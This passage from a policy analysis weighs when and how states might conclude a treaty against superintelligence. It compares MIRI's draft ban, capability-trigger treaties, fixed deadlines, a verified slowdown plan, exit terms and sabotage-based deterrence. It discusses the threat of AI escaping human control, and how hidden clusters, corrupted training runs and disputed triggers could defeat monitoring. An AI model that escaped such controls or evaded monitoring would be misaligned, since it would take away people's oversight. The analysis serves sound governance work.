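Under rule one with a 10% tolerance, a 2045 deadline requires F to be no more than 10% by 2047 if the lead time is two years, or by 2050 if it is five. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the probability of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, and even the superforecasters of 2022 put it at 20.5%. Someone who defends 2045 must therefore be more sceptical than either group, accept a much higher risk, or propose banning only superintelligence and expect takeoff to last decades.

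The last option is the most defensible, but under rule two it also requires assumptions about K, q and the treaty's cost. The survey's dates and takeoff answers imply that the yearly chance of superintelligence rises to about 1% by the mid-2040s. With K at five years' GDP and q at 10%, waiting stops being worthwhile at that point if the treaty costs about 0.5% of world GDP, or some $600 billion a year. If it costs much less, states should sign sooner. With q at 50%, the treaty would have to cost 2.5% of GDP for 2045 to be the right time to start.

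The lead time would have to be close to two years, for inspections of a kind that nobody has ever carried out. It would also be necessary that q not fall while states wait, which means neither the United States nor China could get so far ahead in the next nineteen years that it lost interest in signing.

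## Would an immediate treaty or a capability trigger serve better than a fixed date?

Instead of setting a calendar date, states could impose limits on superintelligence as soon as they can agree on them, or sign a treaty whose limits begin when a measurable event, called a trigger, shows that AI has become dangerous. The table compares these two designs with a treaty concluded in 2045.

| | Immediate ban | Trigger | Fixed date of 2045 |
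|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes sooner than expected | Limits already apply, if states signed in time | Limits begin early, if the test picks up the danger | Limits probably come too late |
| It comes much later than expected | States give up benefits for years | States lose little | States lose little |
| What inspectors must check | Where the chips are and what they compute | The same, plus how close each system is to the danger level | Nothing at first, and then probably more than today |
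| Main political obstacle | The leading countries must give something up now | Rivals must agree on who reads the test | Governments can accept the date and do nothing |

### A ban that starts now

The most detailed plan for stopping now is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI thinks a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, whoever owned it, so its draft covers both civilian and military projects.

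Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances toward it. The stated reason for acting so early is "uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both sign that, but they would disagree about how much the world would give up. If superintelligence is not possible until 2060, the world might forgo three decades of better AI to prevent something that nobody could have built yet.

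The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, so each would have a veto. Other countries would join later. A technical body would carry out inspections and update the limits, which apply to the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into training a model:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
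- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model at all.

These limits are severe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the maximum compute. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train successors on that scale.

Inspectors would mostly watch hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, which leaves few places where new chips can escape notice. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move it into a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden clusters, and any party could request an inspection at short notice.

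The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let a small cluster do the work of a large one. This restriction is much harder to check, since researchers can develop ideas anywhere. MIRI says that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This would mean monitoring a whole scientific profession. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that a handful of people in sole control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

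MIRI also admits that the political will for this doesn't exist. It suggests getting there in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then binding limits. So only the early, confidence-building stages of the "immediate" treaty could start next year.

The best objection to the draft is that nobody will sign a treaty this demanding. A government worried mainly about war might accept a ban on military use alone, but that would leave civilian superintelligence legal. Negotiators would have to choose between a treaty that is easier to sign and one that also bans civilian superintelligence.

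### The campaign for national bans

On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI also calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its most visible progress has been in Britain. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also want Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

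The government replied that the bill is not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government support.

*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar effort in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders wants candidates to start talking about the subject. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in both countries to growing fear that AI will escape human control.

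A national ban can't stop a foreign laboratory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law would affect one of the leading developers, but Google could move the work to California. MIRI estimates that even a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The British campaign makes most sense as a way to get a government that will argue for a treaty, which neither Britain nor the United States has at present.

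ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### Limits get harder to enforce

MIRI has a more technical reason for hurrying. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year, so a treaty's computing limit has to fall just as fast to keep stopping the same models. The next table extends that trend from 2025 and assumes one H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second.

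| Year | Training run equivalent to 10^24 FLOP in 2025 | Time needed on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 32 years |
| 2030 | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 48 days |
| 2035 | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Under 5 hours |
| 2045 | 3 × 10^14 FLOP | Under a third of a second |

By 2035 a home computer could do this training within about two days. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, but if it would have taken 10^30 FLOP in 2025, a million times MIRI's maximum, then by 2045 one chip could do it in just over three days. Inspectors would then have to monitor every chip in the world, which no inspectorate could do.

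The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because the trend may not last twenty years and the easy improvements may run out. But that gives only limited support to a 2045 deadline. If the trend continues, somebody will probably have built superintelligence long before then. If it slows so that the required computing halves every two years, the requirement still falls a thousandfold in twenty years, and a treaty that relies on counting chips is still much weaker in 2045 than it would be in 2028.

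Negotiators could also limit research, as MIRI proposes, but that would only slow the decline from the day the limits begin. Researchers would still know the algorithms published in the previous nineteen years.

### A treaty that waits for a signal

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in late 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". Until then, companies could continue training. After that, a company could still train a general system if it showed a regulator that the annual risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002%, a threshold the proposal takes from nuclear reactors.

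Public AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere would decide when AI had come too close to superintelligence. The argument for using them is that they know how to test models and don't belong to the companies. But governments run them, and American officials might be reluctant to announce that an American project had crossed the line if they thought China would keep going.

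A capability trigger has an advantage over a fixed date because it adjusts to the pace of AI progress. If AI speeds up, the limits begin sooner. If it stalls for thirty years, they don't take effect and little is lost. But the trigger delays only the limits. States still have to negotiate the treaty, ratify it and set up inspections before the trigger is reached, so it doesn't justify waiting until the 2040s to start.

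AI can reach a capability trigger much earlier than forecast. A treaty could have set its trigger at a score of 50% on FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which AI beat Benjamin Todd's forecast. A straight line between Todd's figures for 2026 and 2030 reaches 50% around the end of 2027. AI's actual scores suggest that it passed 50% in about February 2026, nearly two years earlier and before an inspectorate due to open in 2027 would have been operating.

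The same case shows how hard it is to choose the test. By September, AI had solved nearly all the problems on FrontierMath, but company leaders still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. A good military trigger would have to measure something closer to the ability to fight a war, and armed forces are unlikely to let foreigners test that.

The trigger also needs a safety margin for the time governments take to react. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, the pace Daniel Kokotajlo estimated early in 2026. If officials need a year to confirm a result, argue about it and halt training, the task length grows eightfold in the meantime, so the trigger would have to go off at an eighth of the dangerous level. If states began hiring inspectors only after the signal and took four years, the task length would grow about 4,000-fold.

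A sudden advance could use up even a generous margin. The TIME article itself warns that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training. MIRI also objects that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every computer that could run it, which is far more intrusive than preventing the training.

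The 0.002% rule has its own problem, because nobody could measure a risk as low as one disaster in 50,000 years of operation. A regulator would need about 150,000 system-years without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. Nuclear engineers estimate such risks by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody can do that for a neural network.

A capability trigger may work as badly when states dispute the signal as when the signal comes late. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any of its main parties bring back UN sanctions through a nearly automatic procedure. Britain, France and Germany started that procedure in August 2025, and when the sanctions returned a month later, Russia and China refused to recognise them. That dispute was about whether Iran had broken a written agreement, and a dispute about whether a secret AI system was "too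 close" to escaping control would be much harder to settle.

For a treaty on military superintelligence, though, the trigger's biggest flaw is that it measures the risk of AI escaping control rather than military ability. A superintelligence that obeys its owner perfectly might never set off the trigger but could still win a war for its owner. The treaty would need a second trigger for military ability, or a flat ban on military use from the start.

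### What a public deadline can do

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the clearest recent attempt to hurry governments with a date. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. It urged governments to agree on limits, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It left the choice of limits to governments, though its backers suggested several, including bans on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear warfare.

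That allowed fifteen months. The Outer Space Treaty, the fastest of the major arms control treaties, took slightly longer to get from formal talks to entry into force, and it set up no inspection body. With less than a month left, states have no such agreement. Within days of the call, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control the technology and said "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

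António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for red lines again in September. On 23 November, before the earlier deadline had passed, Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also describes the summit's closing declaration, which mostly called for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

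A fixed date has advantages over a capability trigger, even though states missed the 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats can plan meetings around a date, and campaigners can ask every government what it will have done by then. When the date passes, anyone can see whether governments succeeded. If a trigger hasn't been met, the public can't easily tell whether AI is still safe or the test is faulty.

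A date loses most of this value if it is too far away. Americans will vote in five presidential elections before the end of 2045, and hardly any minister who promised a treaty by then would still be in office to answer for missing it. The date in the Red Lines call was probably too early to meet, but within fifteen months it had shown that the main obstacle is in Washington. A 2045 deadline wouldn't reveal such an obstacle for nineteen years.

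### A slower race instead of a stopped one

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, is a compromise. The United States and China would agree on a "verified slowdown" (as quoted by Axios), and companies in several countries would move gradually toward superintelligence. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030.

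*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* sets out the main steps:

1. Each country declares its large computers, and the world pauses all new training while negotiators work out the rules.
2. Training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models, although the models' weights, the numbers that make them work, stay secret.
3. Each side puts its new data centres where its rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the owner is supposed to destroy its own chips before the rival can take them.

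The group prefers this to a complete pause because it thinks a pause would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that the race would then resume in worse conditions. It points out that the START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after thirty years.

If outsiders could see all of a company's research, checking whether it followed a rule would be almost trivial. Outside testers currently have to justify each question they ask and wait months for lawyers to clear the answers, according to a METR evaluator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But full transparency would expose extremely valuable company secrets, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China.

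It may be impossible to get both countries to accept that exchange. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like the plan because it gives Chinese firms algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reason. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This is a serious objection, and better inspections wouldn't resolve it, because the two countries would be disagreeing about who comes out ahead. They would need to bargain over that directly, perhaps with the United States giving up some of its lead in return for something else it wants.

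Publishing every algorithm could also make cheating easier. Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that after years of public progress, a secret project might no longer need a giant, visible data centre. The plan's other safeguards would then have to detect smaller and smaller sites.

In the plan's scenario, the two governments make their deal between 2029 and 2031. But in November 2026, four months after publishing the scenario, AI Futures Project announced that it now expects an "intelligence explosion", a burst of AI improving itself, in 2027. On that forecast, the deal would come at least two years late. The group has since published more modest proposals, including one for countries and companies to verifiably disclose how they use their computing power.

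Kokotajlo told Axios that the group should still recommend the policy it thinks best, even though governments are unlikely to adopt it.

### How would the limits end?

States will be more willing to accept limits if they know how to get out of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties handled exit, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty. None of them listed conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They relied instead on fixed terms, votes on renewal and the right to withdraw.

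START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, had a 15-year term and could be extended for five years at a time. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI and finds that the accurate ones are hard to check. A fixed term is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't track whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a much better guide, but governments would argue about whether it was enough. A trigger for starting a treaty has the same weakness.

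He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when states could safely relax the limits. If the states can't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed to put up a large data centre. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and inspectors would use that time to make sure the departing state couldn't start building a superintelligence.

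Five years is short enough for a sceptical government to risk, but letting the limits lapse by default is dangerous. A country that wants to resume the race only has to refuse every proposal and wait. Finke acknowledges that it could also stockpile chips and prepare training runs in advance. A safer rule would keep the limits in place until the parties agree to relax them, although fewer governments would sign that.

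### The case for no treaty, or not yet

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both an immediate moratorium and one that begins when a test detects a dangerous ability. They argue that armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger the moratorium, such as hacking, so they won't stop when a test detects one. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would assume that the other was cheating and carry on.

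Events in 2026 give some support to the first half of that argument. The US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A ministry that objects to a supplier's restrictions is unlikely to welcome restrictions enforced by foreign inspectors.

Hendrycks and his co-authors instead propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that might dominate it or escape control, so each would sabotage the other's project before it finished. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly attack its cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government could try to protect its computers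 by burying them, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

Deterrence requires no signatures, and a wrong forecast does it little harm because it needs no date. But like a trigger treaty, it requires someone to judge when a rival's project has become intolerable. Spies would have to make that judgement with worse information than inspectors would have, and a mistake could start a war. If AI research speeds up so much that the last steps take weeks, the spies may not find out in time. Deterrence also becomes less reliable as training needs fewer chips, because a small project is harder to find and bomb.

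The idea also overlaps with treaty proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, to allow inspections and perhaps to build joint off-switches. They cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which helped keep nuclear deterrence stable by leaving both sides vulnerable. The United States withdrew from it in 2002. MIRI's draft permits narrow cyber or military attacks on a project if every other method fails, so the two camps mostly disagree about whether the threat or the agreement should come first.

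Another reason to hold off is that the United States might lose its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that America and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power. MIRI acknowledges that its draft would give up the American lead. A reader who fears Chinese dominance more than an AI disaster has good reason to reject the draft. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks that whoever wins the race would lose control of the AI.

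It's also unclear how fast China is moving toward AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) reports that an expert told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. If so, Beijing would give up relatively little by signing a ban on superintelligence. But it may also see no urgent reason to sign one, and Chinese companies have their own ambitions.

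The most reasonable argument for delaying a treaty is that the tools to verify it should be built first. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop ways to verify what AI chips are doing, along with prizes, test sites and one fully verifiable data centre. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises the same programme, says these tools would make agreements possible between parties that don't trust each other. Building them addresses the complaint about cheating better than any treaty text could, and governments can start without waiting for a negotiation. The programme also aims to extend the American lead, partly as a bargaining chip, but a longer lead could make Washington less willing to bargain.

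### Could 2045 be a backstop or a review date?

A treaty that starts earlier could still use 2045 as a fallback date. For example, its limits could begin when the capability trigger is met or at the end of 2045, whichever comes first. The limits would then take effect even if the parties couldn't agree on what the test shows.

The value of such a backstop depends on its date. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the trigger fails, and take the researchers' 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A straight line through their figures gives a 16% chance of arrival by 2030 and 46% by 2045. The chance that HLMI arrives with no limits in force is then:

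- with a backstop at the end of 2045, 30% × 46%, or about 14%;
- with a backstop at the end of 2030, 30% × 16%, or about 5%.

The 30% is invented, but the ratio between the results doesn't depend on it. On this forecast, a 2045 backstop leaves almost three times as much risk as a 2030 one. A 2045 backstop would still be better than none, but only if governments didn't treat it as the real deadline.

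2045 works better as a review date than as a deadline. If a treaty entered into force at the end of 2030 with START's fifteen-year term, it would come up for renewal at the end of 2045. The UN's centenary is also that year, which might help bring heads of government to the review conference. The treaty should continue unless its members decide otherwise. If it lapsed automatically, every party would know fifteen years ahead when the race could restart, and could prepare for it.

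However, fifteen years is far too long to leave the technical limits unchanged. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a limit set in 2030 would be about 27 times too loose by 2033. MIRI's proposal would let a technical body change the limits at any time, subject to a council veto, and require a full review every three years. On that schedule, a treaty in force from the end of 2030 would reach its fifth review in 2045.
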